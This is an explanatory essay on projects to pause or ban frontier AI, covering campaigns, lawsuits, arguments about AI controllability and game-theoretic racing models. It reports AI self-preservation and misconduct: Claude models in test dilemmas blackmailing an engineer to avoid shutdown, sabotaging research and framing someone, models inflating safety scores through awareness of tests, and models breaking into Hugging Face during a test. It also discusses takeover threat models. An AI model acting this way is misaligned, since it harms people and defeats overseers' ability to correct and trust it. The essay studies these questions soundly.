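# Projects to halt harmful AI development: the reasons for starting them, their strategies and their risks

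## What projects to halt AI development aim for and what they must show

Projects to halt harmful AI development are campaigns, lawsuits, protests and research efforts by people who want to slow, pause or ban the building of AI systems they expect to do serious harm. A pause stops some development until a stated condition is met, while a ban stops it with no end date. "Halt" here means either a pause or a ban. Most of these projects target frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building more capable ones.

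In *Some reasons to start a project to stop harmful AI* (2024), a short post from August of that year, Remmelt Ellen asked for more of them. Ellen is a coordinator of AI Safety Camp, a programme that puts people into project teams for about three months. The camp had supported many attempts at technical fixes, and Ellen had come to see that work as a losing chase after companies that scale up faster than anyone can make their systems safe. The post invites four kinds of project:

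- Research into a neglected reason for restricting AI. Ellen's example was a planned formal model of why nobody could contain artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work). Ellen went on to lead a project of this kind with the futures researcher Anders Sandberg, and AI Safety Camp puts its grants at $305,000.
- Engineering that demonstrates how a model is already unsafe, or that defines the limits within which a model could be safe. The example is a project on operational design domains, which are descriptions of the conditions under which a machine's makers intend it to work.
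- Outreach, in the sense of continued discussion with particular groups that have reason to worry. Here the example is a project on messaging campaigns aimed at the US Congress.
- Direct action that exposes a mass violation of a civil right and offers a legal way to restrict the companies. The phrase usually suggests blockades, but Ellen's example is a policy paper.

### From open letter to bill

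Before 2022, few people discussed slowing AI as a serious option, even among those who feared it. Katja Grace's 2022 essay was partly a complaint about this. The idea reached a mass audience with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Kahn (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, had signed by 29 March 2023. The count later reached 31,810.

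New organisations followed, and Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes how they differ. The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023 and took its central demand from the letter. ControlAI, an offshoot of the AI startup Conjecture, began the same year and lobbies politicians rather than protesting in the street. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started Stop AI in 2024. According to PauseAI, they did so because its leaders would not let them break the law. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a larger demand than the letter's, a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most mental tasks. The signatories it listed include eight Nobel laureates, as well as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who disagree on most other issues. The number of signatures has grown from almost 65,000 in an early count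 to 134,015.

In 2026, efforts to halt AI development reached Congress and the courts. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won control, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January. In November, a group of nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies from developing more advanced models. Florida and a separate group of eight states had already sought narrower orders against OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Protests also grew. A PauseAI protest in London in the summer of 2025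 drew a few dozen people, and one in February 2026 drew about 300 at its peak, by the estimate in Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Hundreds marched on 21 November and again on 5 December. Anews' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the December march as having Amnesty International's support.

### Five different aims

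People who march together to "stop AI" may want quite different things, and news reports blur the differences further. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. These measures describe a slowdown, but days later Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reported that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models.

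Some supporters of a slowdown want only to make one possible. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing development. They did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said that they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

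A conditional pause is a developer's promise to stop if the other leading developers credibly stop too. Stop The AI Race, a protest group, made this the single demand of its San Francisco march in March 2026, and pointed out that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would be open to it. The writer Robin Sloan joined the group's July march because the demand was a real objective that companies could conceivably meet. The promise is both easy to make and weak because every company can keep it and go on training as long as no other company stops first. A pause would still need someone to set a date and find a way to check that companies had stopped.

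PauseAI goes further in its *Theory of Change*, calling for a worldwide halt to frontier development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. This puts the burden of proof on developers, as did the 2023 letter, whose signatories asked for protocols that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Deciding which systems to halt is harder. In October 2024 PauseAI still set the limit at systems more powerful than GPT-4. Every leading model is now far more powerful than that, so the same limit would stop much more today than it would have in 2023. A limit based on compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, is less vague. Such a compute threshold is a legal limit on models whose training takes more than a stated number of arithmetic operations, such as 10^25. According to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices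 demanding AI regulation*, Stop the AI Race would let people keep using existing systems and would move researchers from building larger models to narrower applications and safety work.

On its own, a ban on superintelligence might interfere less with what companies do this year than a pause would, because it lets development continue until somebody decides that a planned system would be superintelligent. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition that could be lifted only with broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Strictly, that makes it a pause with very demanding conditions. Sanders and Casar propose no conditions for lifting their ban. They also count as superintelligence any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, even if it doesn't exceed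 human cognitive ability. The first part of their bill to affect companies would be a temporary pause on the most advanced systems until a new federal department writes safety rules.

Other projects want limits on particular uses. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen restrictions on their systems. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* covers the dispute, which concerns domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Meeting the employees' demands in full would not stop any training run. Ellen still wants to ally with people who have complaints of this kind, including artists whose work companies take for training, workers facing shoddy automation and residents near polluting data centres. Such alliances add supporters, but some of them have different aims. At the February march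 in London, one musician told Transformer that he favoured licences for legitimate uses of AI over an outright ban.

### The claims a project depends on

Ellen spends most of the post on why AI development is dangerous and why safety research is not keeping up. That is only part of the argument. Someone deciding whether to start a project has to believe five things:

1. Continued development risks serious harm.
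2. Safety work alongside development will not be enough.
3. A halt is feasible.
4. This project makes a halt more likely.
5. The project's side effects are smaller than its benefit.

The nonprofits that sued in November support the first claim with both incidents and arguments. They point to cyberattacks by AI systems and to company leaders' statements that the technology might one day destroy humanity. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* also reports Amodei's estimate of a 1 in 4 chance that things go "really, really badly". The attacks are good evidence of what present systems do when safeguards fail, but inferring a permanent loss of control from them requires further argument. Amodei's estimate is an informed opinion with no method behind it that outsiders can check.

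There is testimony for the second claim from inside the companies. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote in 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. (Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend.) This supports a slowdown, and perhaps a pause. Ellen believes something stronger, that there are fundamental limits to controlling machinery that reprograms itself. Present-day failures can't establish this, because it requires an argument about all such systems. This belief also creates a problem for people campaigning for a pause, because if nobody can ever show that a system is safe, a pause until safety is shown never ends and they are in effect asking for a ban.

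The main obstacle to the third claim is race dynamics, the pressure on companies and states to go faster because rivals might get ahead. Formal models can show under what conditions that pressure prevents restraint. PauseAI relies on past treaties, such as those against blinding laser weapons and ozone-destroying CFCs, and on the structure of the chip industry, in which Nvidia designs nearly all the chips for large training runs, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on ASML's machines. The treaties prove that states sometimes give up a technology, but they are weaker evidence about one that governments expect to bring both wealth and strategic power. Design studies provide part of the missing evidence by working out how inspectors could verify a halt.

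The fourth claim is about the project itself, and it needs a theory of change, the chain of steps by which a project expects its activities to bring about its goal. PauseAI expects its volunteers to protest and lobby, which will build public awareness and support and make politicians feel responsible, until a few countries open treaty talks and others join. Surveys and experiments can test single steps, and the record of past campaigns can test several together. Larger marches are evidence about the first step only. It is also hard to tell whether a campaign caused a result. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman said a security breach had forced the pause. The company's own models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Campaigners had been asking for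 a pause for three years and may have made the decision easier, but Altman did not credit them in his statement.

Projects to halt AI development can have harmful side effects whether or not they succeed. A halt delays useful AI and may give less careful developers the lead. It may also create a compute overhang, a stock of computing power and know-how that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. A campaign can do damage even if it never comes close to a halt. For instance, a movement's more extreme groups can raise or lower support for its moderate ones, which is known as the radical flank effect. Models and design studies provide evidence on the side effects of a halt, while experiments and campaign records provide evidence on those of campaigning.

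### Weighing the claims together

The five claims fit into an expected-value comparison, which weights each possible result by its probability. Let p be the amount by which the project raises the chance of a halt. Let H be the harm that a halt would avert, after subtracting the damage the halt itself would do, and D the expected harm from the campaign. C is what the money and working time are worth to the people who give them up, and B is the good that the same people and money would do in the best other project. Starting makes sense if both of these hold:

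p × H − D > C

p × H − D > B

Claims 1 and 2 mostly determine H, claims 3 and 4 determine p, and claim 5 determines D and reduces H. Claim 2 also affects B, since for many founders the best other project is safety research. Someone who thinks that research is futile expects more from a halt and gives up less to pursue one. This may be why people who roughly agree about the danger can disagree sharply about campaigning.

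All the numbers in this example are invented. Five people plan to spend a year and $500,000 lobbying for a treaty. Suppose a halt would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 6%, including all side effects of the halt. If one unit is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, H is 40,000 units. The group has a 1 in 10 chance of winning over a key committee. If it does, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the government opens talks it would not otherwise have opened. If those talks open, there is a 1 in 50 chance that they produce a working halt that would not otherwise have happened. Multiplying these chances gives a p of 1 in 10,000, so p × H is 4 units.

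Suppose there is also a 1 in 50,000 chance that the group's mistakes prevent a halt that would otherwise have happened. D is then 0.8 units, which leaves 3.2. If the money and time are worth 1 unit and the same people could achieve 2.5 units in alignment research, the project passes both tests. If the chance of such a mistake is instead 1 in 20,000, D is 2 units and the remainder falls to 2, which is still more than the money and time are worth but less than the research would achieve.

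Surveys and historical cases are not precise enough to distinguish 1 in 50,000 from 1 in 20,000, so the formula is unlikely to settle a real decision. It is more useful for finding where people disagree. The budget also often seems to be the least important term. AI Safety Camp estimated that $230,000 in stipends would support more than 150 people for three months, or about $1,500 each. At such prices C is close to zero, and the choice depends on what else those people could be doing and how much damage they might do, which a small budget does not limit.

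## Arguments that AI development cannot continue safely

People who want AI development to stop often disagree about why it can't continue safely. Ellen thinks that nobody could ever control a certain kind of machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem since the 2000s, think control may be possible one day, but not with anything like present methods. Many supporters of a pause think a sizeable chance of disaster is reason enough, and some campaigners point to harm that AI companies are already doing. The stronger claims would justify more drastic action if true, but are much harder to establish.

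### Machinery that maintains itself

Ellen learned the impossibility argument from Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher of design, and defends it at length in *The Control Problem*. They call it substrate-needs convergence, where a substrate is the physical material of a system. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a short introduction, restricts the argument to AI that forms a fully self-sufficient machine ecosystem. Such an ecosystem would run its own mines, power stations and chip factories without people, and nothing like it exists yet.

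*What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, sets out the argument in nine steps. Condensed to six, it runs:

1. No system, however intelligent, can sense, model and act on the whole world in full detail, so it will have effects that it did not foresee.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades and copies itself keeps changing, and some of the changed parts will happen to behave in ways that help them persist and spread.
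3. Selection favours those parts over parts that serve the system's original goals.
4. Preserving the original goals would take more control than any system could have.
5. Artificial parts need conditions that living things can't survive. Making silicon wafers, for instance, takes deadly temperatures and chemicals.
6. Artificial systems will outcompete living ones, and so will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, whatever goals their designers gave them.

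None of this requires the machinery to want anything. Ellen compares it to small dinosaurs whose hair-like growths evolved into feathers without any dinosaur intending to fly.

Hardly anyone disputes that control is always incomplete, but incomplete control is often enough. Ellen accepts that what matters is whether the control available exceeds the control needed. The claims about variation and selection are more open to doubt. Computers can copy code exactly and check the copies for errors, so a designer could make accidental variation very rare. Ellen and Landry reply that variation also comes from what the system learns and from new connections between its parts. That seems right to me for any system worth building, since one that never learned would be of little use.

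Ellen agrees that the argument depends on the claim that preserving the goals would take more control than any system could have. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* leaves out the proof of this claim. When a reader asked for a link to it, Ellen answered that few people would recognise it as a proof and asked for patience. The summary offers an analogy instead. The pressure of a gas is predictable because the movements of its molecules average out, while the paths of three bodies orbiting each other are not, because small errors grow. A planet full of machinery might well resemble the three bodies. But control doesn't always require long-range prediction. An autopilot can hold a course by measuring and correcting many times a second, even though nobody can forecast next month's wind.

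One commenter on the summary made a similar objection, that people run many systems with very low failure rates and that small errors don't necessarily build up until the whole system fails. Ellen could best reply that people have a reason to keep their industry from poisoning the planet, because they would die too, and that this reason would not apply to self-sufficient machinery. That explains why one safeguard would disappear, but not why deliberate control would have to fail.

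Ellen's project with Anders Sandberg attempts to fill this gap with mathematics. According to *Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability*, conveying the model to Sandberg took eight hours of conversation. The term "hashiness" comes from hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that a tiny change produces an unrelated output. If an AGI's effects on the world were like that, a control system simpler than the AGI could not identify the lethal outputs in advance. A theorem to this effect would not show how hash-like real systems are.

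The claim that machines and living things can't coexist also has gaps. A critic commenting on *The Control Problem* said that machines could use the rest of the solar system, and that evolution has sometimes produced symbiosis. Ellen replied that some of the machinery would always stay behind, since leaving takes more resources. The critic then gave India's sacred cows as an example of a more intelligent species restraining itself for generations. Ellen rejects such analogies because people are not self-sufficient machinery. That is true, but the argument against coexistence itself relies on analogies with evolution.

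The critic concluded that Ellen had shown at most that the control problem is practically unsolvable, not logically unsolvable. Ellen answered that practical unsolvability would also justify restricting AI companies. It would, but what is impractical now may become practical later, so Ellen gives up the case for a permanent ban with this answer.

### The dispute over 99%

In October 2024 Stop AI put the probability of AGI causing human extinction at more than 99%. Its press release argued that nobody can prove, by experiment or mathematics, that an AGI won't eventually want something that leads to our extinction. Ellen, one of the group's organisers, conceded in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) that this was a leap in reasoning. The lack of a proof that AGI is safe is not evidence that extinction is nearly certain. Nobody can prove that AGI would cause extinction either, and the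 same reasoning would then put the chance of survival above 99%.

Ellen tried to repair the argument by adding time. Failures will occur at some unknown rate, and over a long enough period they push the risk past 99%. Suppose the chance of a fatal failure is q in every year, independently of other years. The chance of at least one within n years is then

1 − (1 − q)^n

If the yearly risk q is 1%, the total risk passes 99% after about 460 years. If q is 0.01%, it takes about 46,000 years. But if the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never reaches 2%. Ellen's argument therefore depends on the disputed claim about control, that nobody can keep pushing the yearly risk below some fixed level above zero.

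The time span matters as much as the floor. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, put the probability of human extinction over the next ten years below one in a million, and Ellen agreed for extinction caused by AI. The two figures are compatible because one covers a decade and the other an indefinitely long future, but few readers of the press release would have guessed this. A danger so distant is a reason to stop before machinery becomes self-sufficient, but by itself it is a weak reason to stop this year.

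The press release also claimed that AI experts put the chance of extinction at 14–30%. Ellen warned that the 30% came from a small survey with a self-selection problem. Oscar Sykes, a reader, then pointed out that 14% was the mean answer in the larger survey for an outcome extremely bad for humanity, and that the median was 5%. Ellen acknowledged the mistake. The most popular reply, by the user titotal, warned that readers would see only the 99%, look up what experts think, and find that only a fringe minority believes that figure, even among people who worry about AI.

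### Proofs about the limits of control

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, reaches a similar conclusion by another route. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop:

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place.
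- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it waits for no order and drives to a gym, because the passenger could do with a workout.

Yampolskiy argues that people cannot have both control over AI and safety. For example, a self-driving car with more discretion leaves its passenger with less control, but one with less discretion will carry out foolish or malicious orders. He concludes that people can at best hope for safer AI, never 100% safe AI.

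Yampolskiy's conclusion follows only if safety means that nothing ever goes wrong. A car that waits until it reaches the shoulder to stop still gives its passenger a good deal of safety and control. Yampolskiy argues that safety cannot be partial where extinction is possible. But a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction and a one-in-two chance call for very different policies, even though both fall short of 100% safety.

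*Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs, premise by premise, the case that Yampolskiy made on a podcast. He compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, arguing that it would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more, with no second chance. The premise about bugs is the weak one, because most bugs are harmless and engineers design aircraft so that a single fault doesn't bring them down. His point about self-modifying systems is stronger. They can store parts of their code elsewhere, so a proof about the original program no longer covers the whole system.

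Other researchers base their arguments on theorems. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) proves that safe policies make up a vanishingly small share of all possible policies, and that checking whether a system is safe is coNP-complete, which means roughly that no known method is fast in every case. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* argues that complete control, defined as full predictability plus total adherence to safety requirements, is unattainable. Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects many more such results. One is that no procedure can decide, for every system able to run arbitrary programs, whether it has a given alignment property.

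These results limit what anyone can guarantee about all systems, or about the hardest ones. Developers only have to check the system they want to use, and they can design it to be easier to check. They also don't choose policies at random. People write programs that play good chess, even though such programs are a vanishingly small share of all programs. Requiring full predictability is also too strict. Few people can predict a strong chess program's next move, but everyone can be confident that it will be legal. Großmann concedes that worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

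Großmann's paper is also awkward for campaigners because it starts from the premise that alignment is unsolvable but does not call for a halt. Großmann instead wants continuous monitoring of AI's effects, clear responsibility for whoever deploys it, and institutions that can absorb the damage. Even if nobody can guarantee alignment, the conclusion that nobody should build AI needs a further premise, that imperfect control would be fatal and not merely harmful. The theorems do not include that premise, but Landry and Ellen at least try to supply it.

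Researchers also disagree about which side has to prove its case. Yampolskiy notes that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before investing in it, and that nobody has published a proof that AI can be controlled. He also found no rigorous proof that it can't be. He quotes Yudkowsky, who calls impossibility an enormously strong claim because it covers every design that anyone will ever think of and a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky said he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances if it had 200 years to work on the problem and no penalty for failing.

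### "Not with present methods"

Yudkowsky is pessimistic because he does not expect researchers to have 200 years to make AI safe, or the chance to fail safely along the way. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would kill everyone. They say that developers grow modern AI instead of designing it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and nobody knows what goals the resulting system has. The book's main analogy is with evolution, which selected people for having children. People came to like sweet things and sex, and later invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence whose goals had similarly drifted from its training would have uses for the resources that people live on, and would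 win any conflict over them. Engineers usually learn from failures, but in this case nobody would survive the first serious failure to learn from it. They therefore want an international treaty to stop the work everywhere.

The philosopher William MacAskill, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book in 2025, thought their analogy between evolution and AI training was a poor guide because developers, unlike evolution, can test a model in situations they choose, look inside it and retrain it. He also objected that they treat imperfect alignment as if it meant catastrophic misalignment. Clara Collier, in the magazine *Asterisk*, argued that their case depends on a jump in capability so sudden that lessons from weaker systems become useless, and that they do little to defend this assumption. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that however gradual progress is, some system will be the first that could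 take over, and nobody can test in advance how it will behave once it can.

So a lot depends on whether the good behaviour developers instil under one set of conditions carries over to others. Researchers can at least study this in current systems.

### How far alignment training carries over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime. The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resists very similar temptations, but this reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

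Claude was also trained on a different kind of example, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice without being tempted itself. About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. The advice also improved scores on a broader audit, while training on the near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour on audits outside the test. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The gains from such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

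These results count against the view that training can only teach surface behaviour. They also show that a good score can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near-copies of the test, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Großmann cites a related experiment in which models trained on descriptions of safety evaluations refused more harmful requests on safety benchmarks, which suggests that a model's awareness of testing can inflate its score.

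Kutasov and colleagues regard training on a test's own scenarios as risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much elsewhere. They think the original fault arose because nearly all of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chat. On this account, when the models had to act on their own with software tools, they fell back on the text they had first learned from, which includes many stories about misbehaving AIs. Developers can't train for every situation, so new kinds of work may expose similar gaps. None of these results concerns a system more capable than the people overseeing it.

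Attempts to understand models by looking inside them have had similarly uneven results. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that a method that caused great excitement in 2023 worked on artificially simple models but disappointed on real ones. Researchers gave up on finding a single technique that would explain everything and went back to trying many. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire reported that roughly 90% of the neuron directions in one modern language model have a single main function. *I Can See Everything*, a long assessment of this work, calls it solid and important but finds no sign in it that anyone is about to solve alignment.

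"Present methods" are also changing. Digital Magazin's *Alignment sofort automatisiert* describes an Anthropic system that searches the literature, proposes a training method, tests it and keeps what works, without continuous human direction. It improved scores on all ten kinds of misbehaviour it worked on, without making the models less capable. Each score came from the benchmark for that one fault, so the doubt about whether improvements carry over applies here too. Still, if AI can speed up alignment research this much, Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about current techniques may need revising soon.

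### A sizeable chance of disaster

Someone can reject the book's claim that death is nearly certain and still want a pause. Großmann quotes a 2026 statement by MIRI that calls extinction "a live possibility" and concludes that AI development should stop until someone has solved the alignment problem. That premise is much weaker than the claim in the book's title. The argument also requires that the disaster would be irreversible, that waiting would make it less likely, and that the benefits of waiting would outweigh the harms.

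The median estimate of 5% in the survey of AI researchers is enough to make this a serious argument. No regulator would license an aircraft with a 5% chance of killing everyone aboard. If all of that 5% were extinction, the expected loss would be 400 million of the roughly 8 billion people alive.

The argument's obvious weakness is its estimate of the risk. Ellen, who has every reason to favor high estimates, calls asking people for such guesses "a lousy epistemic process". Grilo's estimate of one in a million is 50,000 times smaller than 5%. Part of that gap comes from his ten-year limit, but experiments are unlikely to resolve the rest soon. The argument doesn't require a precise figure, though, since it still holds if the true risk is 1% and fails only if the risk is far lower, around one in a million.

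Großmann objects on different grounds, arguing that alignment can't be solved once and for all. People's values change, AI itself may change them, and systems that behave well on their own can behave badly in groups. If that's right, a pause "until alignment is solved" would never end. Campaigners could avoid this by asking for a limit on risk, for instance that developers show that the chance of catastrophe is below a stated figure. They would then have to say who measures the risk, but results like those of Kutasov and colleagues could at least bring the end of the pause closer.

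### Consent

According to the consent argument, a company may not expose everyone on Earth to a risk of death without their agreement for the sake of benefits that it judges worthwhile, even if its judgment is correct. Medical researchers follow the same principle when they may not try a promising treatment on people who haven't agreed to it, even if most patients would benefit. Stop AI made a rough version of this argument in its press release, citing a 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans said that regulators should actively prevent superintelligent AI, and accusing OpenAI and the US government of disregarding the will of the people. Ellen was more cautious, noting that clicking an answer in a poll takes little commitment.

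Taken literally, the principle that no one should be exposed to a risk without their consent would forbid driving and flying, which impose small risks on people who never agreed to them. A halt would also affect people who hadn't agreed to it, such as patients who might have lived to see a cure, though many philosophers think that withholding a benefit is less serious than imposing a danger. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a more workable rule in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic arguably meets this test, but superintelligence would meet it only if its benefits reached nearly everyone and the risk were small enough to be worth taking for each of them.

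Grilo suggested to Ellen that the market protects people from harmful AI, because they will pay more for AI that serves their welfare. Ellen replied that companies can sell harmful products by hiding the costs, as tobacco and oil companies did. A simpler reply is that a purchase shows only the buyer's consent, while the risk of extinction also falls on people who bought nothing. A vote would be a better measure of consent, but it would exclude people in other countries and future generations.

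### Harms that AI is already doing

Another reader worried that Stop AI's protest came too early because the public saw no immediate danger. Ellen answered with a list of present harms. The list includes the familiar complaints about copyrighted training data, shoddy automation and environmental damage from computing, as well as the use of personal data, OpenAI's treatment of some workers it paid, cheating in schools, disinformation and deepfakes.

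This argument is easier to defend in public than arguments about superintelligence because it needs no forecast and the people harmed can describe what happened to them. Some of the harms are better established than others. Grilo pointed out that global unemployment was only 5.3% in 2022, after decades of rapid automation. That is some evidence against mass unemployment, but individual workers, such as illustrators, can still lose their clients.

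Stopping companies from training larger models would not remove the deepfakes made with existing ones or pay artists for past work, though it might well reduce the demand for new data centres. Licensing rules, laws against deepfakes and limits on where companies can build would deal with most of the listed harms more directly. Großmann gives another example. Public bodies rely on the fact that writing hundreds of comments or applications takes effort, and AI makes it easy enough to swamp them. Existing models can already do this, so the affected bodies have to adapt whether or not anybody trains a better one.

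### From argument to demand

Campaigners differ on what would persuade them to let development start again. Nothing would persuade Landry and Ellen, so their argument supports a permanent ban, though strictly only on self-sufficient machinery. They need a further reason to stop the training of frontier models today, for example that companies will be much harder to stop later. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept a restart if somebody found methods of a different kind, so their ban is in effect a pause with no expected end.

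The argument that AI poses a sizeable, unresolved risk supports a pause until the risk falls below some limit. The consent argument supports a pause until the people at risk have had a fair say, and they might choose to proceed even if the risk hasn't changed. Arguments about present harms support limits on particular uses and practices, and most of these limits would allow frontier training to continue.

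The argument from unresolved risk is easier to defend than the other arguments for a halt because it doesn't depend on a theorem or a confident prediction. A pause campaign that also claims that safe development is impossible gives its opponents something easier to attack.

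## Models of racing, restraint and delay

The most common objection to a halt is that whoever stops only hands the lead to someone less careful. The blogger Scott Alexander argued roughly that campaigners would mostly slow down American companies, especially the friendliest and most careful ones, so reckless developers would reach advanced AI first. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, answers that this assumes AI development has the incentives of an arms race. She used three small games to work out when that assumption holds.

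### Three games

Two players each choose once whether to build. Building lowers a player's payoff by 1 unit, and each player has 10 units to lose. In the arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. In the suicide race, everyone loses everything if anyone builds. In the safety-or-suicide race, building has a 50% chance of destroying everything, and otherwise the outcome is the same as in the arms race. Each cell gives your payoff and then your rival's.

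| | Arms race | Suicide race | Safety-or-suicide race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only you build | 9, −10 | −11, −10 | −1, −10 |
| Only your rival builds | −10, 9 | −10, −11 | −10, −1 |
| Both build | −1, −1 | −11, −11 | −6, −6 |

In the arms race, each side does better by building, whether or not its rival builds. Building yields 9 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −1 instead of −10 if the rival builds. Both sides therefore pay for weapons and neither gains anything, which is a prisoner's dilemma. In the suicide race, a rival's decision to build is no reason to join in, because joining would only add the cost of building to a side's losses. In the safety-or-suicide race, each side's best choice is to copy its rival.

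Grace chose 50% as an illustration. If the chance of doom is p, your expected payoffs are:

| | Your rival refrains | Your rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You build | 9 − 20p | −1 − 10p |
| You refrain | 0 | −10 |

If its rival refrains, a side gets 9 − 20p from building and 0 from refraining, so building is better only if p is below 0.45. If its rival builds, building yields −1 − 10p and refraining yields −10, so building is better only if p is below 0.9. Each side therefore does best by building when p is below 0.45, whatever its rival does. Between 0.45 and 0.9 it does best by copying its rival, and above 0.9 by refraining.

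The median AI researcher's estimate of 5% for an extremely bad outcome is far below 45%, so anyone who accepts both that estimate and Grace's payoffs should conclude that AI is an arms race. Campaigners may not like that conclusion, but it is not an argument against an agreement. At a p of 5%, two racers expect −1.5 each and would both do better by stopping together. However, a player who builds alone expects 8, so an agreement would need a penalty of more than 8 units to deter cheating. If p were 40%, a penalty of just over 1 unit would be enough.

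Between 0.45 and 0.9 an agreement needs no penalties, but it does need trust. You should refrain if the probability that your rival refrains is more than

0.9/p − 1

The confidence required is 80% if p is 0.5, 50% if p is 0.6 and 20% if p is 0.75. Inspections could provide that confidence even if nobody could punish a breach. If p is above 0.9, good information is enough to stop players from building. Grace compares this to eating sand, which the whole world avoids without a treaty because hardly anyone wants to do it. But players act on their own estimates of p, so if one player puts it at 0.95 and its rival puts it at 0.05, the rival will build.

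### What the payoffs leave out

Grace admits that she made the numbers up and that extinction is more than ten times as bad as the cost of building powerful AI. The lower threshold is very sensitive to how bad extinction is. If extinction is a loss of 100 units and everything else stays the same, the payoff from building alone is 9 − 110p, and racing is always best only if p is below about 8%. If the loss is 1,000 units, the threshold falls below 1%.

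The upper threshold depends on how bad it is to lose the race, not on how bad extinction is, because a rival who builds exposes you to the same danger whether or not you build too. In Grace's games, the loser is exactly as badly off as the dead, at a loss of 10 units, and the threshold is 0.9. If the loser lost only 2 units, nobody should build once p passed 0.5. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore still disagree about racing, because they disagree about how bad a Chinese lead would be.

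Companies and the public also have different payoffs. In a short version of her argument for TIME, Grace writes that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, though it may matter a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame and fortune. A company can therefore stand to gain from winning a race that would be disastrous for its customers whoever wins.

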